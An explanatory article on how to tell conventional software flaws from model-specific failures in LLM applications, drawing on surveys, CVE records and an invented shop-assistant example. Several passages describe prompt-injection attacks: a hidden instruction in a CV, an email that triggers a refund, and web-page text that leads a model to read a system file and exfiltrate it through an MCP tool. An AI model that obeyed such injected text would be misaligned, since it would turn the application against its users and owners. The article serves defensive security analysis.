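# The boundary between conventional cybersecurity and AI security in applications built on language models

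## How an application built on a language model works, and the security terms needed to discuss it

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the reply. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The rest of the application is ordinary software, such as code that collects the input, databases, tools that act on the outside world, and a screen that shows the result. Examples include customer-service assistants, coding tools and programs that summarise email.

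Some security failures in applications built on language models come from conventional flaws, which are kinds of software weakness that programmers knew about before language models existed and know how to fix, such as a missing check on who may open a record. Others are model-specific failures, which arise from how a model learns or processes its input and which no known fix removes completely. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly what each part of an application does, which an invented example can illustrate.

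### One request through a shop's support assistant

An online shop runs an assistant that reads customers' support emails. The assistant can search the order database, issue refunds of up to £50, and post replies on a web page that the customer and the shop's staff open in their browsers. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4821 arrived cracked and asks for a £35 refund.

The email comes in through the interface, in this case the support inbox, which anyone can write to. There it crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that its owner trusts to different degrees.

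The application code, a conventional program written by the shop's developers, then searches a document store that holds the returns policy, product pages and staff notes on earlier complaints. It retrieves the passages that look most relevant to a cracked kettle, a step usually called retrieval-augmented generation. There is a trust boundary here too, though it is easier to miss. The shop wrote the returns policy, but the staff notes quote customers, so a stranger's words can enter by this route weeks after the stranger sent them.

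Next the code assembles the prompt, which is everything the model will receive. It contains the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt: be polite, discuss only orders, refund no more than £50. It also contains the email, the retrieved passages and a description of each tool. The code sends the prompt to the model, which may well run on another company's servers.

The model returns only text and has no connection of its own to the order database. Its first output is a short structured request to use the order search tool with the number 4821. The application code reads the request, runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and sends the full prompt to the model again. The model's second output is a request to use the refund tool for the sum of £35, and its third is a reply to the customer.

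The assistant is an agent because the model chooses actions over several steps. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of traditional software and AI models, and distinguishes tools that collect information from tools that change something. The order search collects information, while the refund tool moves money, so the step from model output to refund is the most important trust boundary for the shop's finances. The model's output depends on everything in the prompt, including the customer's words. A developer can put the £50 limit in the instructions, in the refund tool's code, or in both, but only a check in the code enforces the limit regardless of what the model produces.

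The last part is the output display. The application code places the reply in a web page, and a browser renders it. Because browsers run any script in a page, the display is another boundary, between text of uncertain origin and the reader's logged-in session.

An agent's exposure to attack depends largely on how much freedom its designers gave it. Kim and colleagues grade agents on seven dimensions, including the trustworthiness of the input, the actions available and the range of tools. The shop's assistant is high-risk on input because it takes text from anybody, and on actions because it can change records. It is less risky on tools because the developers fixed the list in advance. In the same survey, Kim and colleagues find only one line of attack on a plain chatbot with no tools or outside data, from what the user types to what the model outputs.

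### What the model receives

In the developer's code, the prompt is a list of messages, each labeled with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the incoming request, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and often tool for results such as the order record. Software called a chat template converts this list into tokens, the numbered word fragments on which models operate, and inserts special marker tokens where one message ends and another begins. The model receives only the result, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls "a single flat token sequence".

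In rough outline, the sequence for the kettle starts with a marker that opens the system message, followed by the instructions about politeness and refunds. Another marker opens the user's turn, which contains the passage from the returns policy and then the customer's complaint. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

The model literally continues the text it is given. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, warns that without that final marker, the model may go on writing the user's message instead of answering it. The markers work because training has tied the model's behaviour to them. The guide compares two chat models that were built from the same base model but use different markers, and notes that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse.

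They also indicate priority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended scheme, in which system prompts outrank user messages and the model should treat tool output as information, not as commands. But the model has to learn this ranking, and it still receives the developer's and the customer's words in one stream. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes many of the vulnerabilities in LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

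### Vulnerabilities and how the industry records them

Security engineers use "weakness", "vulnerability" and "exploit" more strictly than everyday speech does. VulDB's *Vulnerability* quotes the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit. A weakness is a type of mistake, such as pasting a customer's text into a database command. A vulnerability is that mistake in a particular place, such as the order search in one version of the shop's software. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the vulnerability.

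A sink is an operation that can do harm if an attacker controls its input. The support assistant has at least three: the database query, the refund call and the web page that displays the reply. Much of a security review consists of tracing paths from untrusted input to a sink and checking what would prevent an attack along each path.

Three public reference systems build on these ideas. CVE lists individual vulnerabilities and gives each one a unique identifier. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, the identifier lets different parties discuss and share information about the same vulnerability. CWE catalogues types of weakness. CVSS scores severity from 0 to 10, and the score rises with the ease of the attack and with the damage to the secrecy, correctness or availability of the system. A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet without a password scores higher than an otherwise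 identical one that requires a login. The basic score describes the flaw in general, so it can be a poor guide to the danger for a particular organization.

The non-profit organisation MITRE's annual ranking of the most dangerous weakness types shows the link between the first two. MITRE compiled the 2025 ranking from the weaknesses behind 39,080 CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

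### Five attacks older than language models

Five conventional attacks recur in LLM applications. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, with path traversal also in the top ten, as reported in SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025).

- SQL injection is possible when an application builds a database command by pasting in text from outside, so that text containing SQL, the standard database language, changes what the command does. A doctored order number could make the shop's order search return every customer's records.
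- Cross-site scripting is possible when an application puts someone's text into a web page without neutralising it first, and the next visitor's browser runs any script the text contains. A script on the shop's reply page could act with the login of the staff member reading it.
- In server-side request forgery, an attacker induces a server to send a request to an address of the attacker's choosing. If the assistant fetched photographs of damaged goods from links in emails, a link could point it at an internal system that outsiders cannot reach.
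- In path traversal, an attacker supplies a file name that includes steps up into parent folders, and the application opens a file outside the folder it meant to serve. A request for an invoice might then return the server's configuration, passwords included.
- Unsafe deserialization exploits the way programs save structured objects as bytes and later rebuild them, since some formats let the saved bytes specify code to run during the rebuilding. An application that rebuilds such an object from an untrusted source may let the sender run code on the server.

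None of these requires a language model, but a model can be part of how any of them happens. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses SQL injection to show where its scope ends. It includes SQL injection when a model writes the SQL or when untrusted database content ends up in a prompt, and otherwise leaves it to general software security.

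### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model obeys as if it were an instruction from the developer or user. It is indirect when it arrives through content the model reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model does so. In the shop's case, an email about a kettle could contain, near the bottom, an instruction to refund a different, more expensive order.

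That email counts as indirect injection here because the shop gives it to the model as material to work on. The label is debatable, because NIST calls an attack direct when the attacker is the system's primary user, and a customer writing to a support desk may or may not count as the primary user.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. If the same customer coaxed the assistant into explaining how to make napalm, that would be a jailbreak. It would embarrass the shop, but it would not take the shop's money or expose other customers' data.

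Jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in whose rules the attacker gets around. A jailbreak defeats restrictions that the model's maker built in, and it can succeed against a bare model with no application attached. Prompt injection turns an application against the people it is meant to serve. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of blog posts, Willison (2025) counts an attack as prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text together. Willison insists on this distinction because a filter trained on known jailbreaks may stop a request for napalm instructions but let through an email that tells an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. Nothing in the email looks forbidden, and it is harmful only because of who wrote it and what the assistant can access.

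Other writers distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection less sharply. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection, or its goal. This is reasonable, since many applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who overrides those rules has arguably done both. Willison concedes the overlap. The two terms are still worth keeping separate, because the damage from prompt injection grows with every tool and data source a developer connects. An attacker who hijacks a translation program might make it talk like a pirate, while one who hijacks a support assistant can make it pay out money. Because the model receives instructions and data in one stream, nobody has found a way to rule out such hijacking inside the model.

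### Where the two fields came from

Computer security became a discipline when many people began to share one machine and needed protection from each other. In a 1975 paper, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for such systems. One was least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. Another required the system to check every access to every object. Ye and colleagues still cite the paper for the premise that application security depends on controlling who can influence what. The web later created new ways to apply or neglect these principles. SQL injection attacks existed by the 1990s. David C writes that they peaked around 2010 and that better defaults followed after a decade of breaches.

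The study of attacks on models began separately, with classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. NIST traces early work to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, and then to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed how to get past the linear classifiers in spam filters. Such a filter adds up weights for the features of a message, such as its words, so a spammer can get a message through by adding enough innocent words. Other researchers attacked the training data, first in systems that generated signatures for computer worms (2006) and then in spam filters (2008). In 2013 two teams independently found that they could use gradients, the calculus used to train neural networks, to find small changes to an input that change the network's answer. With images, the changes could be too slight for a person to notice.

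This work became adversarial machine learning, and language models brought it into contact with ordinary application security. In September 2022, Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for a trick that Riley Goodside had been discussing on Twitter. He chose the name because the trick resembled SQL injection. The two fields are still separate. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Researchers in adversarial machine learning also usually say "privacy attack" for what a security engineer calls a breach of confidentiality.

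## Four ways to tell a conventional flaw from a model-specific failure

NIST's division between attacks on models and attacks on the surrounding platform works only if people can tell which side a given vulnerability falls on. Researchers decide this in at least four ways: by where the flaw sits, what kind of data it involves, whether an attack needs the model, or whether anyone knows a complete fix. The same CVE can count as an AI flaw because of where it sits and as a conventional flaw because a complete fix is known.

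### Where the flaw sits

The location criterion classifies a flaw as an AI flaw if it is in AI software. Few people would defend this as a definition, but researchers often use it to choose what goes into a dataset. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier researchers often collected vulnerabilities by affected project, without checking whether a model played any part in the attack.

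Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) began their own collection this way in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They searched GitHub with keywords such as "LLM", "GPT" and "RAG", kept active projects with more than 1,000 stars, and removed tutorials and books by hand. They then looked up reported vulnerabilities by project name. They dropped reports from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 because, they reasoned, older flaws were less likely to be closely related to language models.

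A script can apply this method by matching project names, and the results suit anyone who needs to know what to patch. But the method counts some conventional flaws as AI flaws and misses some failures that do involve a model. Ma and colleagues cite a path traversal flaw in Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models. An attacker can exploit it without involving a model, and a photo-sharing site could have the same bug. The method would also miss an email that hijacked the shop's support assistant, because the assistant belongs to a retail system that nobody would list as AI software.

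### What the flaw involves

Wang and colleagues collect vulnerabilities by location, then sort them by resource. They call a flaw LLM-specific if it arises from a resource characteristic of LLM systems, such as model files, prompt templates, datasets or generated output, and traditional if it doesn't.

One of their examples is CVE-2024-2952, in LiteLLM, a gateway that lets an application use many different models through one interface. LiteLLM read a model's chat template from a configuration file that came with the model and passed it unchecked to a general-purpose template engine, so a malicious file could run code on the server. A web developer reviewing LiteLLM might well not realize that a chat template can contain a program. The resource criterion helps reviewers notice such files.

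It is less good at separating kinds of failure. CVE-2024-5389 is a flaw in Lunary, a platform for managing LLM applications, that let a user from one organisation create, edit or delete prompts belonging to another. The fix is to check who owns a record before changing it. Wang and colleagues concede that such flaws come from traditional attack methods, but count them as LLM-specific because they now affect LLM workflows. This classifies a flaw by what it affects rather than how it works, so the same flaw in a system that stores invoices would count as traditional.

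People can at least apply the scheme consistently. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of the vulnerabilities, and their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. After they clarified the guidelines, it rose to 0.91 on a fresh sample. That is high, but it doesn't show that the distinction is useful.

### Whether the attack needs the model

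Ma and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, which concerns the exploit chain, the series of steps from the attacker's input to the harm. They define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as "a software vulnerability triggered by the action of LLMs", and explain that exploiting it must involve a model. The model's action can take three forms:

- The model generates something executable, such as Python code, a database query or a shell command, which then reaches a sink.
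- The model makes a decision, such as which tool to use or what arguments to give it, and the attack depends on that decision.
- Other software handles the model's output unsafely when displaying, parsing or evaluating it.

The three forms overlap, since code that a model generates does no harm until other software runs it. The overlap hardly matters for deciding whether a flaw qualifies, because fitting any one form is enough. Ma and colleagues use the term "LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities" for flaws in LLM systems that fit none of the three.

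Public records rarely show whether an attack needs a model, so five security researchers reviewed the candidates by hand. They traced the attacker's input from its entry point through model outputs, tool calls and program logic, then decided whether the model was a necessary step. They excluded cases with too little evidence from the LLM-in-the-loop group, so their count of such cases is probably too low.

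Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use a looser test in their survey, which includes a classical flaw if the language model changes the attack path or the impact. Counting impact brings in many flaws that a stricter test would exclude. The Lunary flaw can be exploited without a model, but a tampered prompt may change the answers customers later get from a model, so the flaw arguably qualifies for their survey and fails Ma and colleagues' test.

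Even the strict version has a serious limitation, because it can show that an attack involved a model without showing what was broken. A developer who concludes that the flaw is in the model may overlook a mistake in the surrounding code.

### Whether a complete fix exists

The fourth criterion is whether developers can fix the flaw or only make it rarer and less damaging. It comes from the reasoning in David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre, although David C does not present it as a way of classifying CVEs. A confused deputy is a privileged program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, for instance by making the program check whom it is acting for. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection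 but cannot rule it out. David C suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Classified by remedy, a failure is conventional if a known fix eliminates the whole class of such failures, and model-specific if none does. The terms "conventional flaw" and "model-specific failure" are based on this distinction. It helps a team decide whether to apply a fix or plan for the failure to happen again.

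Classifying a failure by whether it has a complete fix makes the answer depend on what people know at the time. David C writes only that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. If someone built a model that reliably kept instructions apart from data, prompt injection would become a conventional flaw, even though nothing about past attacks would have changed. Conventional security also has problems without a complete fix, such as employees falling for phishing emails, so the lack of a fix cannot by itself make a failure model-specific.

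Checking whether a fix exists doesn't give a single answer when an attack confuses the model and then exploits careless code. The code can be fixed but the model's confusion can't, so the classification depends on which of the two is being assessed.

### Four real vulnerabilities

CVE-2024-11394 is a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for working with language models. The library's source code includes scripts that convert model files from other formats, including that of Trax, a deep learning library. If someone converts a malicious Trax file, code hidden in the file runs on their computer. This is unsafe deserialization, and the attack doesn't require any model to generate output.

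Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8. Hugging Face rejected the report a month after receiving it. *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting transformers package* (2024), from the security company Snyk, rates the severity as low and gives the maintainers' reasons: the flaw affects only accessory scripts, an attacker could not realistically get someone to convert a malicious file, and the only mitigation would be to remove the scripts. From version 4.48.0, Hugging Face left the scripts out of the packaged library but kept them in the source code.

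CVE-2023-29374 is a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building LLM applications. LangChain's LLMMathChain component answered mathematical questions by having the model write Python and then running that code with exec, a function that executes any Python it receives. Anyone who could steer the model could therefore run code on the machine. *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies it as injection, a type of weakness much older than language models.

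LangChain's developers shipped a fix in version 0.0.142, according to the vulnerability database Safety. An AI-generated summary from the security company Wiz adds that they replaced exec with numexpr, a library for evaluating mathematical expressions. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023) records that attackers could also run arbitrary code through numexpr's evaluate function, a problem that LangChain's developers fixed in version 0.0.308. The ordinary remedy took two attempts, but both changed what the software did with a piece of text, and neither required a better model.

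CVE-2025-5273 is a flaw in mcp-markdownify-server, a program that converts documents and web pages to a simple text format. The program is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, and one of the tools it offers would return any file on the server's machine. Snyk's *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package* (2025) demonstrates an attack that starts with hidden text in a web page. When the model fetches the page, the text instructs it to read a system file with the tool and then request a web address with the file's contents attached, which sends them to the attacker.

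The official records of this flaw differ slightly on which versions are affected. *CVE-2025-5273 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists all versions as vulnerable and gives the flaw a score of 6.9. OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists 1.0.0 as the first safe version. The standard remedy is to restrict the tool to one folder, and a version of the tool's code in Glama, a directory of MCP servers, includes such a check.

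CVE-2025-9141 is a flaw in vLLM, software that runs models on a server for applications to use. When a model requests a tool, vLLM has to convert the text of the arguments into values such as numbers and lists. The parser for one family of models, Qwen3-Coder, used Python's eval function for arguments whose type it did not recognise. Since eval runs Python expressions, a user could execute code on the server by getting the model to put that code in an argument. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), the attack works only if the server's operator has turned on tool use and selected that parser, and the attacker has a login. The vLLM developers fixed the flaw in version 0.10.1.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* scores it 8.8 and explains that it would be critical if it didn't require a login.

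The original advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025) reproduces, describes the vLLM flaw as unsafe deserialization. The Transformers flaw has the same label and the same score, 8.8. The label and score alone don't show that only one of the two attacks needs a working model.

| Vulnerability | By location | By resource | By exploit chain | By remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-11394 (Transformers) | AI flaw | AI flaw: a model file | Conventional | Conventional |
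| CVE-2023-29374 (LangChain) | AI flaw | AI flaw: generated code | AI flaw: the model writes the code | Conventional for exec; no complete fix for the injection |
| CVE-2025-5273 (mcp-markdownify-server) | AI flaw, if an MCP server is AI software | AI flaw, if a tool request is generated output | AI flaw: the model chooses the tool and the file | Conventional for the tool; no complete fix for the injection |
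| CVE-2025-9141 (vLLM) | AI flaw | AI flaw: generated output | AI flaw: vLLM evaluates the output | Conventional |

### Why the verdicts differ

The flaws look more conventional as you read the table from left to right. All four are in software that people build or use for AI, three need a model, and all four contain faulty code that a programmer can correct. That last result partly reflects the choice of cases, because a CVE usually describes a mistake in a particular product.

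Now suppose the shop assistant's refund tool works correctly, checking that the order belongs to the customer and that the sum is under £50. A customer hides an instruction in an email, and the model approves a £35 refund that a careful employee would have refused. The failure is model-specific by exploit chain, because the attack needs the model, and by remedy, because no known fix reliably stops a model from obeying such text. By location it would not count at all, because no code is faulty.

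The criteria can give different results for the same flaw because a model's involvement in an attack and the difficulty of the repair vary independently. In the vLLM case, the attack works by manipulating the model, but the developers can prevent it without improving the model. They need only stop using eval on the arguments, so that the server no longer runs any hostile text the model may write.

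Ma and colleagues tested repairs on this basis. To check whether a patch worked, they replayed malicious outputs prepared in advance, rather than trying to trick a live model, and looked at what the surrounding software did with them. They describe whether an attacker could get a model to produce such output as "an upstream security issue beyond our scope", and a good patch has to work even if an attacker always can.

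One of their cases, CVE-2024-12911, illustrates where that patch belongs. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, ran SQL that a model had written, and a malicious query could create files on the server. An automated repair tool blocked queries that contained dangerous keywords, but it also rejected harmless queries in which "attach" was part of a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database feature to forbid the dangerous operations, however the query was worded.

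An ordinary fix may still take a lot of work. In Ma and colleagues' dataset, the median correct patch changes 43 lines for an LLM-in-the-loop flaw, compared with 14 for other flaws in LLM systems. They attribute the extra work to the code that controls what a model's output may do. Developers should allow more time for such repairs, but programmers know how to do them.

### If the model had followed its developer perfectly

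One way to clarify the model's contribution is to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if the model had followed its developer's instructions perfectly and ignored everyone who had no right to instruct it.

An attack on the Transformers flaw would still work if the model were perfectly obedient, since the harm does not depend on anything a model does. For the Markdown server, Snyk's attack would fail, because a perfectly obedient model would convert the hidden text in the web page without acting on it. These answers agree with the exploit-chain criterion.

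The vLLM flaw is different because an attacker could exploit it without manipulating the model. For example, a coding assistant might have a tool that saves programs and takes code as its argument. If the developer left the argument's type undefined, the model could pass along a user's code exactly as asked, and the parser might run it. An exploit can therefore require a model without requiring the model to misbehave, and the exploit-chain criterion does not separate such exploits from those that do require misbehavior. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes the second kind, in which an attacker combines prompt injection with a flawed tool.

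The question has no clear answer when the developer's instructions don't cover what the model should do. LLMMathChain's task was to turn mathematical questions into Python. If a user typed a calculation with a harmful function call inside it, it is unclear whether a perfectly obedient model would copy the call or leave it out. A sensible developer would want it left out, but that is a guess, and two reviewers could reasonably guess differently. Similarly, if the shop told the assistant to refund damaged goods and didn't mention evidence, the assistant follows its instructions when it refunds a customer who lies about a cracked kettle, and the shop still loses £35.

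It can also be unclear who the developer is. An attacker with direct access to a vLLM server can write the system prompt and tool descriptions, so a model that obeys the developer perfectly helps the attack. If the attacker is an ordinary user of someone else's application, that obedience may prevent the attack. The advisory's phrase "any authenticated user" covers both situations.

Cases like the Markdown server pose a further problem because two things have to go wrong. A perfect model would have stopped Snyk's attack, and so would a tool that opened only permitted files. Anyone who asks about only one of them will blame that one. It is fairer to ask about each in turn, and to remember that developers can build a perfect tool of this kind but can't yet build a perfect model.

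### Choosing a criterion for the job

The exploit chain is the best basis for counting flaws when the aim is to measure how much risk comes from putting models into software. The choice of basis makes a large difference to the count. Of the 98 flaws that Wang and colleagues call LLM-specific, only 24 fall in their category for generated output, the one that most clearly involves a model's action. Location is the better basis for counting the vulnerabilities that a company running AI software has to deal with, because the company must patch a path traversal flaw in its chat interface whether or not the flaw has anything to do with language models.

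The remedy criterion is the most useful for repairs, provided that a team applies it to each weak point rather than to the attack as a whole. For the Markdown server, the team would restrict the tool to one folder, then plan for the possibility that text on a web page will still cause the model to reveal something from that folder. The resource criterion helps earlier, when a team is deciding what to inspect and might otherwise forget that model files and chat templates can carry code.

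Assigning responsibility is the hardest of the three purposes, and none of the four criteria was designed for it. The counterfactual question is a reasonable start. If the harm would remain with a perfectly obedient model, as in the vLLM case with the coding assistant, blaming the model's maker makes little sense. If the harm would disappear, the maker may bear some of the blame, but so may a developer who gave an imperfect model a tool that could read every file on the machine.

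But sometimes the parties agree on the mechanism and still disagree about responsibility. Zero Day Initiative and Hugging Face did not appear to disagree about what a doctored Trax file could do. They disagreed about whether users who convert a stranger's model file should be able to rely on the library to protect them.

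## Conventional flaws in AI software: how common they are and how they are fixed

Most known vulnerabilities in AI software are conventional flaws. Estimates of the share that are AI flaws range from under 1% to 18.5%, mostly because researchers defined AI flaws differently and compared them with different amounts of ordinary software.

### Why the counts differ

Wang and colleagues began with 4,157 reports from vulnerability databases, security companies and huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. After discarding duplicates and old or irrelevant reports, they had 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects. They classed 431 of these (81.5%) as traditional and 98 (18.5%) as LLM-specific.

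Most of the 98 flaws are conventional if that means they have a known fix. Twenty-eight are unsafe deserialization of model files. Another 13 are faulty access controls in LLM workflows, some of which let outsiders change a model's prompts. Programmers know how to fix both. The attack passes through a model's output in only 24 cases, or 4.5% of the total.

Ma and colleagues searched three public databases for flaws in the 230 open-source components that huntr lists as targets, and found 2,888. Their reviewers set aside 2,772 as unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, 41 needed the model to act and 75 did not. Those 41 are 1.4% of all the flaws collected, but 35% of the flaws related to language models.

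The two teams also differ on which flaws are relevant. Wang and colleagues kept 529 flaws from 77 projects, while Ma and colleagues kept 116 from three times as many components. Because Wang and colleagues selected by project, they would probably include a flaw in an LLM project's login page, while Ma and colleagues probably would not.

The lowest figure, 11 of 1,229, is Ma and colleagues' count for an older dataset called LLMSCBench. To build it, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and traced every Python library they required, directly or through other libraries. They found 8,862 libraries, counting different versions separately, and gathered the known vulnerabilities in all of them, some dating from 2008. An application that needs a library for reading images adds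 that library's known vulnerabilities to the dataset, so the share involving a model was bound to be tiny.

| Dataset | What the total covers | Total | Attack needs the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Flaws in 77 LLM projects | 529 | 24 | 4.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, before review | Flaws in 230 components | 2,888 | 41 | 1.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, after review | Flaws related to language models | 116 | 41 | 35% |
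| LLMSCBench | Flaws in the libraries beneath 3,859 applications | 1,229 | 11 | 0.9% |

The 24 in the first row is approximate because Wang and colleagues did not apply Ma and colleagues' test. The figure comes from Wang and colleagues' category for applications that use a model's output without checking it.

Flaws that depend on the model are rare in these datasets, but they tend to be severe. Ma and colleagues found that 21 of their 41 such flaws had a critical rating, a much larger share than among the conventional flaws they examined. In 20 of the 41, the application ran code or expressions that the model had written, which largely explains the high ratings.

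### What the public records leave out

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories from GitHub's database that mentioned LLM-related terms and were published between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories had no field showing whether a model was involved, so the researchers reviewed the 133 affected packages by hand and found that 33 had little to do with language models.

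The advisories covered 99 types of weakness, none of them new, and code injection was the most common. The type alone may not show how an attack works. For example, an advisory for spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing, is labeled code injection. The label correctly describes the faulty code, but readers can't tell from it that the attack arrives through a prompt template. Shifat and colleagues read a sample of 100 advisories in full and judged that 18 involved prompt injection.

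That is far above the 1.4% in Ma and colleagues' full collection. The sample was more recent and left out packages unrelated to language models, and reviewers could give one advisory several labels. Attacks through prompts may also have become more common as developers built more agents, but these studies don't show how much of the gap comes from that and how much from the differences in method.

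Vulnerability records omit some failures. A CVE normally identifies a product and the affected versions. If a correctly programmed support assistant follows instructions in a hostile email, there may be no faulty version to list and no patch to announce. Shifat and colleagues found no advisories about misinformation or leaked system prompts in their sample, and suspect that this reflects reporting practices more than how often these problems occur.

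All four datasets also omit hosted services, because they cover only flaws in open-source software. A company that runs an application on its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer at once, and it has less reason to publish the flaw because customers have nothing to install. A database that one company leaves open to the internet would not normally get a CVE either, because the mistake is in that company's setup. The missing cases include both model-specific failures and conventional flaws, so nobody knows whether the published percentages are too high or too low.

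The counts also depend on where researchers look for flaws. Of the 529 vulnerabilities Wang and colleagues studied, 348 came from huntr, where researchers have a financial reason to examine some projects closely and ignore others.

### Known flaws on public servers

Publishing a fix doesn't help until operators install it. To find out how many had, Wang and colleagues selected 233 remotely exploitable flaws in 21 projects. They searched for public copies of the software using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, and got 353,211 results, of which 63,243 still responded. Of those that responded, 28,870 (45.6%) appeared to have at least one of the flaws.

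Three projects account for 91.6% of the vulnerable services: Ollama, which lets people run models on their own machines; Open WebUI, a chat interface; and Dify, a platform for building LLM applications. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects how people maintain these three popular programs. About 76% of Open WebUI services had a known flaw, compared with 9% of services running Gradio, a toolkit for demonstrating models.

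Wang and colleagues inferred all this from version numbers, without trying to break in. They acknowledge that this method can err in both directions. For example, a service could be safe despite its version number if its operator had disabled the affected feature or patched it by hand.

In a second scan, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched every public IPv4 address for servers running the program Ollama, once a day from February 2025 to February 2026. For each of five known flaws in Ollama, the study checked whether servers with an outdated version later switched to a fixed one at the same address. Between 0.43% and 2.90% did, depending on the flaw.

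The share of servers whose version had an authentication bypass fell from 61% to 41% in the two months after the fix, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software, rather than because operators upgraded existing ones. Some operators may have replaced an outdated server with an updated one at a different address, which would count as a departure and an arrival, so the true rate of upgrading is probably higher than 2.90%.

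Even so, turnover doesn't reliably remove old flaws. In 2024, Ollama's developers fixed Probllama, a vulnerability that lets attackers run code remotely. The share of servers with a vulnerable version still rose over the year from 7.9% to 9.3%, because people kept putting servers online with a release from before the fix.

Developers leave old flaws in place too. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the code repositories of 52 open-source language models. Among those with a file listing the packages they need, 75.8% listed at least one vulnerable version. Only 17.3% of the 52 had ever merged a change that dealt with a vulnerability. When maintainers did update a package, half of the updates came within 11 days of a safe version's release, so some maintainers respond quickly, but most of the others seem not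 to check for vulnerable packages. Some of these repositories may be abandoned, since their average year of creation is 2021.

### Path traversal

Path traversal is the most common class in Wang and colleagues' data, with 121 of the 529 flaws. One likely reason is that LLM applications accept many files from outside, including documents, datasets and models.

CVE-2024-7034 is a flaw in the part of Open WebUI that accepts uploaded models. According to *CVE-2024-7034* (2025), an entry in GitLab's vulnerability database, the program chose where to save a file by joining its upload folder's path to the file name supplied by the user, without checking whether that name led outside the folder. An attacker could therefore overwrite files elsewhere on the server, and overwriting a system program or configuration file might let them run commands. The flaw has a moderate severity score of 6.5, largely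 because the attacker must already have a highly privileged account.

The standard fix takes a few lines of code. The program keeps only the last part of the supplied filename, or generates its own. It then works out the full destination path and refuses to write outside the upload folder. Running the program under an operating-system account that can't write to other folders also helps, in case a developer forgets the check elsewhere.

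In May 2026 GitLab's entry still listed no solution and covered versions only up to 0.3.8. Users of later versions would have to look elsewhere, perhaps in the code, to find out whether their version includes the check.

### Server-side request forgery

LiteLLM, a gateway to many models, can hold an organisation's API keys for model providers. Applications send their requests to LiteLLM, which adds the right key and forwards each request to the provider. Anyone who has a key can use that provider's models at the organisation's expense.

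CVE-2024-6587 let the sender of a chat request choose where LiteLLM would forward it. NIST's *CVE-2024-6587 Detail* (2024) explains that LiteLLM added the organisation's OpenAI key to the forwarded request. An attacker could use the flaw to steal the key, rather than reach an internal system, by directing the request to their own server.

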